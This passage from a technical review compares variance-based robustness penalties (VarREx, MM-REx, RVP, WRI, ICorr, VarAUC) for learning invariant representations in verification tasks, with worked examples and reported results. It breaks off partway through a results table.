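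2y · d² − 2(1 − y) · d · max(0, m − d)

Positive pairs contribute the first term, and negative pairs closer than the margin m contribute the second, which has the opposite sign. Near an optimum the two terms almost cancel, leaving a small difference between two noisy averages.

The review *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (2024) explains that most randomly drawn negative pairs already satisfy the margin and add little to the gradient. In Slavutsky and Benjamini's simulation, each environment has ten positive and ten negative pairs. If on average one negative pair in ten lies within the margin, about 35% of environments have no such pair, and the negative term disappears from their derivative.

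Squaring makes matters worse. If the true derivative in an environment is D and the derivative for a single pair has variance σ², the squared estimate from n independent pairs has the expected value

D² + σ²/n

Averaging over more environments does not remove the second term. Training can reduce it by shrinking all distances, since the derivative is zero for every pair when d = 0. This is the verification counterpart of the collapse to the always-zero predictor. The network update also multiplies the estimated derivative by its own gradient, so each step combines two noisy quantities from the same few pairs. A variance penalty computed from small samples has a similar upward bias, but it uses losses or AUCs directly, without first differentiating them with respect to a dummy classifier.

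Slavutsky and Benjamini attribute the noise to the high variance of sampled pairs and cite *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020). That paper mentions noisy gradients in the context of training on only the most difficult pairs, whereas Slavutsky and Benjamini draw pairs at random. Their explanation is plausible, but more because small samples give noisy estimates than because of the paper they cite.

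## VarREx: equal loss in every environment

Group DRO protects a model against every mixture of the training groups, but no mixture can be more extreme than the groups themselves. If dark-haired people make up at least 70% of every training group, they also make up at least 70% of every mixture. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) aim to protect against larger shifts. They assume that differences between the training environments indicate which kinds of shift to expect, and that shifts after deployment may go further in the same directions.

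### From mixtures to extrapolation

Write r_e for the risk of a model in environment e, and n for the number of environments. Minimising the largest risk, as group DRO does, is the same as minimising a weighted average of the risks under the worst choice of non-negative weights q_e. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) also allows negative weights, down to a minimum q_min that the developer sets. It minimises

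max over q of Σ_e q_e · r_e, where Σ_e q_e = 1 and every q_e ≥ q_min

The worst choice now gives q_min to every environment except the one with the highest risk, so the quantity to minimise is

(1 − n · q_min) · max_e r_e + q_min · Σ_e r_e

Suppose a model has risks of 0.2 and 0.4 in two environments, and q_min is −1. The worst weights are −1 and 2, and the extrapolated risk is 2 · 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. A second model with a risk of 0.45 in both environments has an extrapolated risk of 0.45. MM-REx therefore selects the second model, even though the first has a lower risk in both environments.

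Negative weights can describe real populations when environments differ in their mix of attributes. If type a₁ makes up 90% of the classes in one environment and 70% in another, weights of −1 and 2 describe a population with 50% of type a₁, and weights of −3 and 4 describe one with 10%. But weights of 2 and −1 would describe an impossible population, with 110% of type a₁ and −10% of type a₂. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that MM-REx can guard against such impossible distributions.

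VarREx, which they call V-REx, replaces the maximum with a variance:

Σ_e r_e + λ · Var(r_1, …, r_n)

They found this version simpler, more stable and more effective. VarREx forces all risks to be equal as λ grows without limit, as MM-REx does when q_min falls without limit.

The gradient shows how the penalty works. Each training step multiplies the gradient of r_e by

1 + (2λ/n) · (r_e − r̄)

where r̄ is the average risk. With risks of 0.2 and 0.4, the multipliers are 1 − 0.1λ and 1 + 0.1λ. If λ exceeds 10, the first multiplier is negative, and training raises the loss in the easier environment. Krueger and colleagues accept this because a model may have a low loss there only by relying on an unstable feature, as it does with colour in Colored MNIST.

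The same property does harm when the loss is low for a good reason. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied training a language model on several versions of the same request. A program can check answers to the multiple-choice versions, but the open-ended versions depend on a less reliable automatic judge. They show that a variance penalty can close the gap in risk between versions by making the model worse on the reliable one. Their fix treats the risk on the reliable version as a fixed target and moves only the other risks towards it. Synthetic environments drawn at random from one dataset have no such trusted reference, so the fix does not carry over to them directly.

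### What equal risk can establish

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risk can identify the causes of a label under three assumptions. The inputs must include all the causes. The environments must differ only through interventions on the inputs, which leave the process that produces the label unchanged. The label must be equally predictable at every input.

The first theorem concerns linear models with normally distributed noise and squared loss. If the environments include three interventions on each input variable, each setting it to a different value, a predictor with equal risk in all of them must use the true causal coefficients. Suppose some coefficients are wrong, and take the affected variable furthest downstream in the causal order. Setting it to a value x makes the risk a quadratic function of x. A quadratic takes the same value at no more than two points, so three interventions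 cannot all produce equal risk. The second theorem covers non-linear models but requires equal risk under every possible intervention on the inputs, and no dataset can include all of these interventions.

Verification data do not fit these assumptions, because nobody intervenes on faces and some pairs are harder than others. A related argument, which is not in the paper, applies to attribute mixtures. With two types of class and a proportion ρ of type a₁, the three kinds of negative pair have frequencies ρ², 2ρ(1 − ρ) and (1 − ρ)². If the share of positive pairs is fixed, the risk of any model is therefore a quadratic function of ρ. A model whose risk is exactly equal at three values of ρ then has the same risk under every mixture.

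Approximate equality guarantees much less than exact equality. Extrapolating the risk from environments with ρ = 0.8, 0.9 and 1 to a population with ρ = 0.1 requires weights of 36, −63 and 28, so an error of 0.01 in the risk at ρ = 0.9 changes the extrapolated risk by 0.63. Environments with widely different mixtures are therefore more useful than many similar ones.

Equal risk alone does not favour good features either. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained networks on Colored MNIST to reach a prescribed risk in both training environments, without rewarding low risk. The networks used colour and ignored the digit.

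### Results on Colored MNIST

Krueger and colleagues compared the methods on the original Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label well in training and misleads in the test environment. These are their average accuracies:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VarREx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
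| Network trained on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Group DRO fails here because colour is the better predictor in both training environments, so using it lowers the loss even on the worst mixture of them. VarREx and IRM differ by no more than the variation between runs. Both used settings that earlier researchers had tuned on the test set, so the table is a better guide to what the penalties can achieve than to what a developer should expect.

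One of those settings is when to raise the penalty weight. The best results came from raising it after about 100 passes over the training data. If the weight rises too early, the penalty pushes the network towards a constant prediction before it has learned anything useful. Raising it late has little effect, because a large network eventually memorises the training set, and ERM alone then brings the loss close to zero in every environment, which leaves almost no variance to penalise. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the weight when overfitting begins, but they based this rule on the Colored MNIST runs and did not test it on another task.

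VarREx outperformed both IRM and ERM in two simulated robot-control tasks with added unstable features. The three performed about equally on standard image benchmarks, where VarREx is still a common baseline, for example in Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*.

### When the input distribution also shifts

Under pure covariate shift, the full input already satisfies the IRM condition, so IRM has nothing to remove and offers no expected advantage over ERM. VarREx can still help when a model lacks the capacity or the data to do well on every kind of input, because it gives more weight to environments with high loss.

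Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that guesses whether an input belongs to class A or class B. Suppose that a wrong guess has a loss of 4 on a class A input and 1 on a class B input. Class A makes up 30% of the inputs in one training environment and 40% in the other. ERM and group DRO both always guess A, with risks of 0.7 and 0.6, but their risk rises to 1 if all inputs are in class B. With a large penalty weight, VarREx guesses B one time in five, and its risk is 0.8 whatever the proportions, which is higher than theirs in training but lower than theirs in the worst case.

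To test this on images, they made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in the frequency of the two digit groups, of particular digits, or of particular shades. VarREx outperformed IRM in all three. They then drew 340 random settings for each degree of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, no setting of IRM beat chance, and VarREx beat chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of runs on the three versions. VarREx can therefore handle a combination of shifts on which IRM fails, but finding a setting that works may require test data.

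A change in attribute mixture also changes which pairs a model meets, so this sensitivity to the input distribution is an advantage for verification.

### When noise differs between environments

Equal loss is the wrong target if some environments are inherently harder. Krueger and colleagues analyse a label Y with one cause X₁ and one effect X₂. In the simplest version,

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ_Y²

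X₂ = Y + noise with variance σ₂²

A predictor a · X₁ + b · X₂ then has the squared-error risk

(a + b − 1)² · σ₁² + (b − 1)² · σ_Y² + b² · σ₂²

where σ₁² is the variance of X₁. If only σ₂² differs between environments, equal risk requires b = 0, and minimising the rest gives a = 1. This is the causal predictor. But if only σ_Y² differs, equal risk requires b = 1, and the best a is 0. VarREx then discards the cause and predicts from the effect.

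VarREx can select a predictor with a higher risk in every environment. Let σ₂² be 2, and let σ_Y² be 0.5 in one environment and 1.5 in the other. The causal predictor has risks of 0.5 and 1.5, while the predictor based on the effect has a risk of 2 in both. If λ is large enough, VarREx selects the predictor based on the effect. IRM keeps the causal predictor because the expected label given X₁ is the same in both environments, however noisy the label is.

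Experiments with larger linear models gave similar results. In one pair of tasks, the squared error in the weights on non-causal variables was 0.001 for IRM and 0.008 for VarREx when the noise in the effects varied. When the noise in the label varied instead, the error was 0.10 for IRM and 19.2 for VarREx. Subtracting the label's variance from the risk in each environment did not solve the problem, and it made VarREx worse on tasks where it had previously done well.

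Worst-case training has a similar weakness. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) describes a setting in which minimising the largest squared error amounts to learning the noisiest environment's regression function and ignoring the other environments. Minimising the largest regret instead avoids this, because regret subtracts the lowest risk achievable in each environment. However, that lowest risk is hard to estimate when an environment is a small random sample.

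In verification, the label is rarely noisy, but the difficulty of the pairs may still vary with the attribute. If photograph quality explains part of the gap between groups in Huber and colleagues' balanced network, a strong VarREx penalty can remove that part only by making the network worse on the easier pairs.

### Variance or standard deviation

Xie and colleagues gave the variance penalty a firmer connection to distributionally robust optimisation by taking its square root. Their method, risk variance penalization (RVP), minimises

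r̄ + λ · SD(r_1, …, r_n)

where SD is the standard deviation. Start with equal weights of 1/n on the environments, and allow any weights that sum to 1 and satisfy

n · Σ_e (q_e − 1/n)² ≤ λ²

The largest weighted risk within this region is r̄ + λ · SD, provided weights may be negative. The changes in the weights sum to zero, so only deviations from the average risk affect the weighted risk, and the worst change is proportional to those deviations. For risks of 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1. With λ = 3, the worst weights are −1 and 2 and the objective is 0.6, as in the MM-REx example.

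RVP and MM-REx are equivalent with two environments. Xie and colleagues show that with more than two, each model has a value of λ that makes the two objectives agree, but this value depends on the model's risks. The two methods can therefore rank models differently.

Standard deviation and variance penalise small gaps between risks differently. For two environments whose risks differ by g, the standard deviation is g/2 and the variance is g²/4. When the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, the gradient of the standard deviation with respect to g stays the same, but that of the variance falls by a factor of ten. The standard deviation can therefore close a gap completely at a finite penalty weight, while the variance tends to leave some of it. However, the variance has a smooth gradient, whereas the gradient of the standard deviation changes direction abruptly when the risks cross, which is a disadvantage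 when they are noisy estimates. Doubling every loss also doubles the average and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a value of λ that suits VarREx for one loss may not suit it for another.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, reach a matching conclusion about features. They study a simple model in which the weight on a feature is the product of two trained parameters. For a penalty of the same leading order as VarREx, the final weight on an unstable feature is

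(|a| − μ) / (m + λγ)

if |a| > μ, and zero otherwise. Here a is the strength of the feature's relation to the label, μ the strength of ordinary weight decay, m the curvature of the loss, and γ the feature's sensitivity to the environment. Raising λ enlarges the denominator but never makes the weight exactly zero. Their experiments with simple models and with neural networks showed this gradual decline for VarREx. IRM behaved less regularly, and its effect did not always increase with the penalty weight. They did not analyse RVP, but in their model a penalty proportional to the standard deviation would reduce |a| itself and so eliminate the feature at a finite λ.

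RVP also gives a rule for choosing λ without group labels. If the n environments are a random sample from a wider population, setting λ = 1.96/√n makes the penalised objective exceed the average risk over that population with about 97.5% probability. For three environments, λ is 1.13. The rule suits synthetic environments poorly because a developer can generate any number of them. With 1,000 environments, λ falls to 0.06 and the penalty almost disappears. The guarantee applies to average risk over similar environments and does not cover a population whose mixture lies outside their range.

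A very large λ can also reduce accuracy. Xie and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 100 on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With sketches held out of training, accuracy in the worst domain fell from 81% to 61% for IRM, but only from 82% to 78% for VarREx and from 82% to 77% for RVP.

### When the shared features themselves shift

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) identifies a failure that can occur when some inputs are harder than others and their frequency differs between environments, even if neither environment has noisier labels. Suppose a predictor uses only shared features and has a loss of 0.1 on clear inputs and 0.6 on ambiguous ones. If 80% of inputs are clear in the first environment and 40% in the second, its risks are 0.2 and 0.4. VarREx penalises this predictor even though its loss on each kind of input is the same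 in both environments.

Weighted risk invariance (WRI) compares the losses after giving both environments the same effective distribution of shared features. It multiplies each loss in environment i by the density p_j of its shared features in environment j:

R_ij = E_i[p_j(shared features) · loss]

The WRI penalty is the sum of (R_ij − R_ji)² over all pairs of environments. In the example, the weighted risk of the first environment is 0.8 · 0.4 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.104, and the second has the same weighted risk, so the penalty is zero. With uniform weights, the WRI penalty equals the VarREx penalty up to a constant.

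For linear regression, Wong and colleagues proved that making the weighted risks equal across environments eliminates all unstable features if there are more environments than unstable features and the weighted environments are sufficiently distinct. They also tested WRI on two versions of Colored MNIST in which the rate of wrong labels depended on the digit. In the second version, the frequency of each digit also differed between environments.

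| Method | Test accuracy, same digit frequencies | Test accuracy, shifted digit frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| VarREx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| WRI | 75.1% | 74.7% |

In an idealised version of the shifted task, the VarREx penalty was nearly three times as large for a predictor that used only the digit as for one that used only the colour. At least part of the loss of accuracy therefore comes from the penalty itself rather than from poor optimisation. All four methods used validation data from the test environment to select the final model.

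WRI is difficult to apply because it relies on the shared features, which training is supposed to find. Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating the densities of the learned features and training the predictor, but they offer no guarantee that this converges. When the attribute is unknown, estimating densities separately in thousands of small synthetic environments would be even harder.

In *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that common examples dominate the average loss in each environment. Their method gives more weight to difficult examples within an environment and uses the weighted loss for both prediction and an IRM-style penalty. In their hardest synthetic test, the method reached 68.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 60.5% when the penalty used unweighted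 losses. The objection also applies to VarREx in verification, where negative pairs of two minority classes are often too rare to affect an environment's average loss much.

### Small environments and noisy losses

VarREx does not require a fixed list of environments. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, write it as the expected risk plus λ times the variance of risk over any probability distribution of environments. Random sampling from a training set provides such a distribution, but small samples inflate the variance penalty much as they inflate IRM's squared gradient. With k independent pairs per environment and a variance of σ² in the loss between pairs, the variance of the estimated risks is on average

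Var(r_e) + σ²/k

For example, suppose the true risks have a standard deviation of 0.02, individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.3, and each environment has 20 pairs. The first term is 0.0004 and the second is 0.0045, so sampling noise makes up more than 90% of the penalty. Training can then reduce the penalty mainly by making individual losses more uniform, without making the model less sensitive to the attribute mixture.

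Wang, He and Cui found in their experiments that the penalties began to damage stable features at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. Only more examples per environment, or a performance measure that varies less between samples, can reduce the noise term.

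## VarAUC: equal performance instead of equal loss

In verification, the loss can change a lot while the model separates classes just as well as before. Slavutsky and Benjamini attribute this to the many easy negative pairs in a random sample. The model soon places these pairs further apart than the positive ones, so its performance levels off early in training, but the distances continue to vary. Unlike the contrastive loss, the AUC depends only on the order of the distances, not their size.

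The following example uses a margin of 0.5, as in all of the paper's experiments.

| Environment | Distances of positive pairs | Distances of negative pairs | Mean contrastive loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| B | 0.3, 0.35 | 0.4, 0.45 | 0.056 | 1 |

In environment A, both negative pairs lie beyond the margin, so only the positive pairs add to the loss. In environment B, all four pairs add to it. The AUC is 1 in both environments, because every positive pair is closer together than every negative pair. VarREx therefore penalises the difference in loss, while the VarAUC penalty is zero because the AUCs are equal.

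The VarREx penalty can do harm here. Slavutsky and Benjamini implemented it with the standard deviation of the losses, so each training step multiplies the gradient of an environment's loss r_e by

1 + λ · (r_e − r̄)/SD

The simulations used λ = 3. Training therefore raises the loss in every environment whose loss is more than a third of a standard deviation below the average. With only A and B, the multiplier for A is −2, so the network moves matching pairs in A further apart, even though this doesn't improve recognition for anyone.

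The difference in loss is still meaningful. The closest positive and negative distances are 0.4 apart in A but only 0.05 apart in B, so new photographs are more likely to cause errors in B. A penalty on the exact AUC discards this information.

### The penalty and the training loop

To estimate the AUC of an environment, Slavutsky and Benjamini compare each of its n₊ positive pairs with each of its n₋ negative pairs:

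AUC_e = (1/(n₊ · n₋)) · Σ_{p,q} 1[d_p < d_q]

Here p runs over the positive pairs and q over the negative pairs, and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the network usually leaves the order of the distances unchanged, so this estimate has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. They therefore replace the step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)):

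soft AUC_e = (1/(n₊ · n₋)) · Σ_{p,q} σ(β · (d_q − d_p))

The larger β is, the closer the soft AUC comes to the exact one. VarAUC is the variance of the soft AUC across the synthetic environments:

R_VarAUC = Var(soft AUC_1, …, soft AUC_n)

The paper's table of settings omits β, although its value affects the penalty. With β = 100, the soft AUC is 1.000 in A and 0.998 in B, so the penalty is almost zero, as intended. With β = 10, the soft AUCs are 0.992 and 0.726, and VarAUC also penalises the difference between A and B. A smaller β makes the penalty more sensitive to the size of the distances, while a very large β gives a useful gradient only where a positive and a negative distance are nearly equal.

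Because the sigmoid is flat at its ends, a small increase in the gap between negative and positive distances changes the soft AUC about 23 times as much in B as in A when β = 10. Training therefore reduces the difference between the two environments mainly by improving B, with little damage to A. The better environment is less protected when many of its comparisons are still close.

Each training step works as follows:

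1. Draw n synthetic environments, each consisting of a few randomly chosen classes, with equal numbers of positive and negative pairs.
2. Compute the average contrastive loss and the soft AUC in each environment.
3. Compute the penalty R from the n soft AUCs.
4. Change the network's parameters θ by a gradient step with learning rate η:

θ ← θ − η · ∇(average loss over the environments + λ · R)

The next step draws new environments. The paper's algorithm omits λ from the update, although the objective includes it and the settings table lists values of 1.5 for the simulations and 0.2 for both image datasets. The objective also sums the environments' losses, while the algorithm averages them. With 200 environments, a λ of 0.2 with the sum has the same effect as a λ of 0.001 with the average, so anyone reimplementing the method needs to know which version the published values refer to.

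The implementation of VarAUC minimises the standard deviation of the soft AUC instead of its variance. The implementation of VarREx also uses a standard deviation, which makes it closer to the RVP method of Xie and colleagues. Their worst-case interpretation of RVP does not extend to VarAUC, because VarAUC adds the standard deviation of one quantity to the average of another.

Using 1 − AUC for both terms would be more consistent. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) does something similar for known groups. It treats 1 − AUC as the risk and maximises the overall AUC while reducing differences between the groups' AUCs.

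### The problem of a single threshold

At a fixed threshold, environments with equal AUCs can have very different error rates. If a system declares a match whenever the distance is below 0.25, it makes no errors in environment A, but in B it rejects both matching pairs. A threshold of 0.38 would solve the problem for these two environments.

Sometimes no common threshold exists. Suppose environment C has positive distances of 0.05 and 0.1 and negative distances of 0.2 and 0.25. Its AUC is also 1, but it needs a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas B needs one between 0.35 and 0.4. Comparing losses doesn't reveal this either. The loss is 0.041 in C and 0.056 in B, and this difference is much smaller than the one between A and B, which can share a threshold.

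*Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning* (2023) calls this problem threshold inconsistency, where different test classes need different distance thresholds to reach similar accuracy. It introduces OPIS, a score that measures how much the error characteristics vary between classes over a target performance range. Recalibrating the threshold after training is difficult in an open world. According to *Learning for Transductive Threshold Calibration in Open-World Recognition* (2023), the vectors of unseen classes are often less compact than those of the training classes, and developers usually lack the information about new classes that they would need to correct for this.

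The objection also applies to fairness constraints based on AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) points out that equal areas under two continuous curves imply only that the curves cross at some unknown point. They may be far apart at the false positive rate a developer wants. Environments B and C are a more extreme case, because their curves are identical and the thresholds still differ.

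Pooling the data from B and C exposes the disagreement. The AUC is then only 0.75, because all the positive distances in B exceed all the negative distances in C. *MIMII DG* (2022), a benchmark for detecting faulty machines by their sound, computes an AUC on data from both its source and target domains because the detector has to use the same threshold in both.

VarAUC could include such comparisons. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* defines an AUC between the positive examples of one group and the negative examples of another. The same AUC can be computed for every pair of synthetic environments, and it is 0 for B's positives against C's negatives. A penalty on these values would discourage a representation that orders distances correctly within each environment but on different scales. Slavutsky and Benjamini did not try this, and their stated aim is a good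 AUC after the shift, not stable error rates at a threshold.

### What makes the estimated AUC vary

VarAUC is supposed to penalise sensitivity to the attribute mixture, but environments also differ for other reasons. They contain different classes, and two people of the same type may look very similar or very different. In addition, each AUC is an estimate from a small number of pairs. The following analysis of these effects is original and does not appear in the paper. The variance of the estimated AUC is the sum of

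- the variance of the average AUC between attribute mixtures,
- the average variance between sets of classes with the same mixture, and
- the average sampling variance for a given set of classes.

Only the variance between mixtures is the target. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate sampling variance for a true AUC of A:

[A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ · n₋)

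with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For the simulated environments, with ten pairs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.12 when the AUC is 0.65 and 0.05 when it is 0.95, if the pairs are independent.

The two-type Gaussian model allows a calculation of the other components. The simulated environments contain two classes each, so all negative pairs in an environment join the same two classes. If their centres are a distance δ apart on a single coordinate and the variance within each class is 1, the AUC of that coordinate is

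½ + 2 · (Φ(δ/2) − ½)²

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging over δ reproduces the AUCs calculated earlier for each kind of negative pair. With 90% of classes of type a₁ and the same variances as before, the components are approximately:

| Source of variance in the estimated AUC | Coordinate serving the majority | Shared coordinate | Coordinate serving the minority |
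|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute mixture | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Particular classes | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Sampling of pairs | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Total | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.022 |

The mixture accounts for less than 2% of the variance on the majority's coordinate. The total variance is still lower on the shared coordinate than on the majority's, but mainly because classes of type a₁ are spread widely on the majority's coordinate, which separates some pairs of them very well and others hardly at all. The minority's coordinate has the smallest total variance, although it is the most sensitive to the mixture. It barely separates most pairs of classes in the training data, so its performance is mostly near chance and varies little between classes.

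In this example, the penalty shifts weight away from the majority's features, which helps if the mixture reverses. However, it does so largely for reasons unrelated to the mixture. Without the ordinary loss, it would shift weight to a coordinate that carries no information.

The direction can change once a representation separates most classes well. Raising the AUC from 0.65 to 0.95 reduces the sampling variance by more than 80%, and the variance between classes also vanishes as all AUCs approach 1. The penalty then rewards a high AUC even if every environment has the same true AUC. VarAUC may therefore improve a model partly by acting as an additional ranking loss. Training a network with a term that raises the average soft AUC, without a variance penalty, could isolate this effect, but Slavutsky and Benjamini's comparison does not include such a network.

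More pairs per environment would reduce the sampling noise. With 100 of each kind, the standard error at an AUC of 0.65 falls to about 0.04. But some classes have few distinct pairs. Slavutsky and Benjamini kept every celebrity with at least three photographs, and three photographs form only three different positive pairs. Drawing ten pairs from such a person repeats some of them, so the formula underestimates the noise. Adding classes to each environment averages out differences between individual classes, but it also makes the attribute mixtures more alike, which weakens the signal the penalty uses.

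The noise also removes much of the standard deviation's advantage over the variance in closing small gaps. In the example, the mixture alone produces a standard deviation of 0.025 on the majority's coordinate, but the total is 0.19, so reducing the mixture's part by a small amount lowers the total by only about 13% of that amount.

### Variance penalties on other quantities

Other methods keep the variance penalty but apply it to something other than loss or AUC. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, proposed ICorr for environments with different amounts of noise in the inputs. ICorr adds λ times the variance of ρ_e to the summed risks, where

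ρ_e = E_e[(f − E_e[f]) · y]

and f is the model's output. They call ρ_e a correlation, but it is strictly a covariance, because the formula does not divide by the standard deviations of f and y.

Jin and colleagues' main example is the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with 10% wrong labels and a colour that disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other. Without noise, VarREx and ICorr both recover the predictor that uses only the digit. Jin and colleagues then added random noise to both bits, with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 in one environment and a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.02 in the other. With this noise and an unlimited penalty weight, VarREx and IRMv1 select the predictor that always outputs zero, which has a risk of 0.50 everywhere. ICorr still relies on the digit and has a risk of 0.1805 on noise-free data, regardless of how often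 the colour disagrees with the label.

For a predictor w₁ · digit + w₂ · colour, the covariance with the label is 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ in one environment and 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂ in the other, so the two are equal only if w₂ = 0. The noise does not affect the covariance because it is independent of the label, but it does affect the squared loss. Even with w₂ = 0, it adds 0.025w₁² to the risk in one environment and 0.015w₁² in the other, so VarREx can equalise the risks of a digit-only predictor only by setting w₁ to zero as well.

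Jin and colleagues also trained networks on Colored MNIST images with noise in one of the two training environments. These are the average accuracies over 100 runs on test images without noise:

| Method | No training noise | Noise variance 0.5 | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 36.9% | 31.2% |
| CLOvE | 65.0% | 15.8% | 31.4% |
| VarREx | 69.0% | 43.2% | 33.0% |
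| ICorr | 68.3% | 53.7% | 44.2% |

ICorr is the most accurate method when the training data are noisy, but it does not solve the noisy tasks either, since random guessing would score 50%. Jin and colleagues prove that the ideal invariant predictor has the same ρ_e in every environment, but they do not prove that every predictor with this property is invariant. They also assume that some function can recover the invariant features from the input, and they acknowledge that this assumption may fail for deep networks.

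For verification, ICorr and VarAUC have different strengths. Suppose f is the squared distance on a shared coordinate in the Gaussian model. If photographs in one environment are blurrier and the variance within each class doubles from 1 to 2, the average squared distance rises by the same amount for positive and negative pairs, so its covariance with the label stays the same. The AUC, however, falls from 0.608 to 0.564, and VarAUC penalises the shared coordinate as though it were sensitive to the mixture. But ICorr depends on the scale of the distances. In environments A and B, the covariance between distance and label is −0.125 and −0.025, so ICorr penalises a difference that VarAUC does not penalise.

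Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, apply a variance penalty to the IRM penalty itself. They argue that the IRMv1 penalty can be small in all training environments merely because the environments are similar and the training loss is low, even if the model uses unstable features. Like Krueger and colleagues, they want to extrapolate by giving some environments negative weights. This works for the risk, which is an average over examples, but not for the IRMv1 penalty, which squares an average. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square the derivative for each example before averaging:

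J_e = E_e[(∂ℓ(w · φ(x), y)/∂w at w = 1)²]

J_e is never smaller than the original penalty for that environment. Their method v-IRMv1 then minimises

Σ_e R_e + λ · (Σ_e J_e + γ · Var(J_1, …, J_n))

where R_e is the risk and γ sets the weight of the variance. A second version, mm-IRMv1, replaces the bracket with the largest extrapolated value of J, as MM-REx does for the risk.

Squaring the derivatives before averaging them prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling, which was the weakness of IRMv1 in the two-bit example. But J_e then also includes the full variation between individual examples. If the derivative has mean D and variance σ² across examples, J_e is D² + σ². With noisy labels, this is positive even for the correct invariant predictor.

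In linear simulations with two training environments, v-IRMv1 reduced the error in the causal weights by 15% to 37% compared with IRMv1, and mm-IRMv1 reduced it by 29% to 72%. On four image datasets, average test accuracy was 68.2% for IRMv1, 69.3% for v-IRMv1 and 68.0% for mm-IRMv1. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute mm-IRMv1's weaker image results to its use of the maximum penalty, because the environment with the largest penalty can change abruptly during training. On PACS, ERM was slightly more accurate than v-IRMv1 (76.7% versus 75.9%).

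These experiments concern classification with given environments. In verification, J_e depends on the size of the distances, much as the loss does. With the dummy multiplier on the distance, J_e is 0.0017 in environment A and 0.025 in environment B, a larger relative difference than in the contrastive loss.

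## Measured results of VarAUC against ERM, IRM and VarREx

Slavutsky and Benjamini compared six ways of training the same network. ERM draws pairs at random from the whole training set. Hierarchical sampling draws them from small synthetic environments but adds no penalty, so it isolates the effect of the sampling. The other four use the same environments and each add one penalty, either IRM, CLOvE, VarREx or VarAUC. Within a repetition, all six networks start from identical weights and use the same data split.

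### Design of the three experiments

The simulation uses the two-type Gaussian model, with five shared coordinates, ten for each type, and some that carry no information about class. The second experiment uses CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and varies the proportion of blond people. The third uses ETHEC, which has 47,978 butterfly images from 561 species, and varies the proportion of species from the families Lycaenidae and Nymphalidae.

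| | Simulation | CelebA | ETHEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share in training | 5%, 10% or 30% | 5% blond | 10% Nymphalidae |
| Share of the same type after the shift | Reversed | 95% | 90% |
| Network | Linear map to 16 numbers | Four convolutional modules, output of 32 numbers | Four fully connected layers, output of 16 numbers |
| Environments per training step | 68 | 150 | 200 |
| Classes per environment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
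| Pairs per environment | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The number 68 comes from a rule in the paper. The developer picks the smallest minority share that matters, here 10%, and an acceptable probability α that no environment in a training step contains two classes of that minority. If φ is the probability that one environment contains fewer than two such classes, the required number of environments is

n ≈ log(α) / log(φ)

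With two classes per environment, φ is about 0.99. Slavutsky and Benjamini set α to 0.5 to keep n small, so about half the training steps in the simulation include no example of separating two minority classes. The same reasoning gives rough estimates for the other experiments. On CelebA, where about one environment in 400 contains two blond people, roughly two thirds of steps include no such environment. On ETHEC, only about one step in eight lacks an environment with two Nymphalidae species.

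### AUC before and after the shift

These are the average AUCs after the shift, with standard deviations across repetitions. The percentages are the minority's share of the training classes.

| Method | Simulation, 5% | Simulation, 10% | Simulation, 30% | CelebA | ETHEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.731 ± 0.007 | 0.808 ± 0.015 | 0.883 ± 0.014 | 0.666 ± 0.001 | 0.786 ± 0.030 |
| Hierarchical sampling only | 0.727 ± 0.009 | 0.810 ± 0.014 | 0.882 ± 0.020 | not tabulated | not tabulated |
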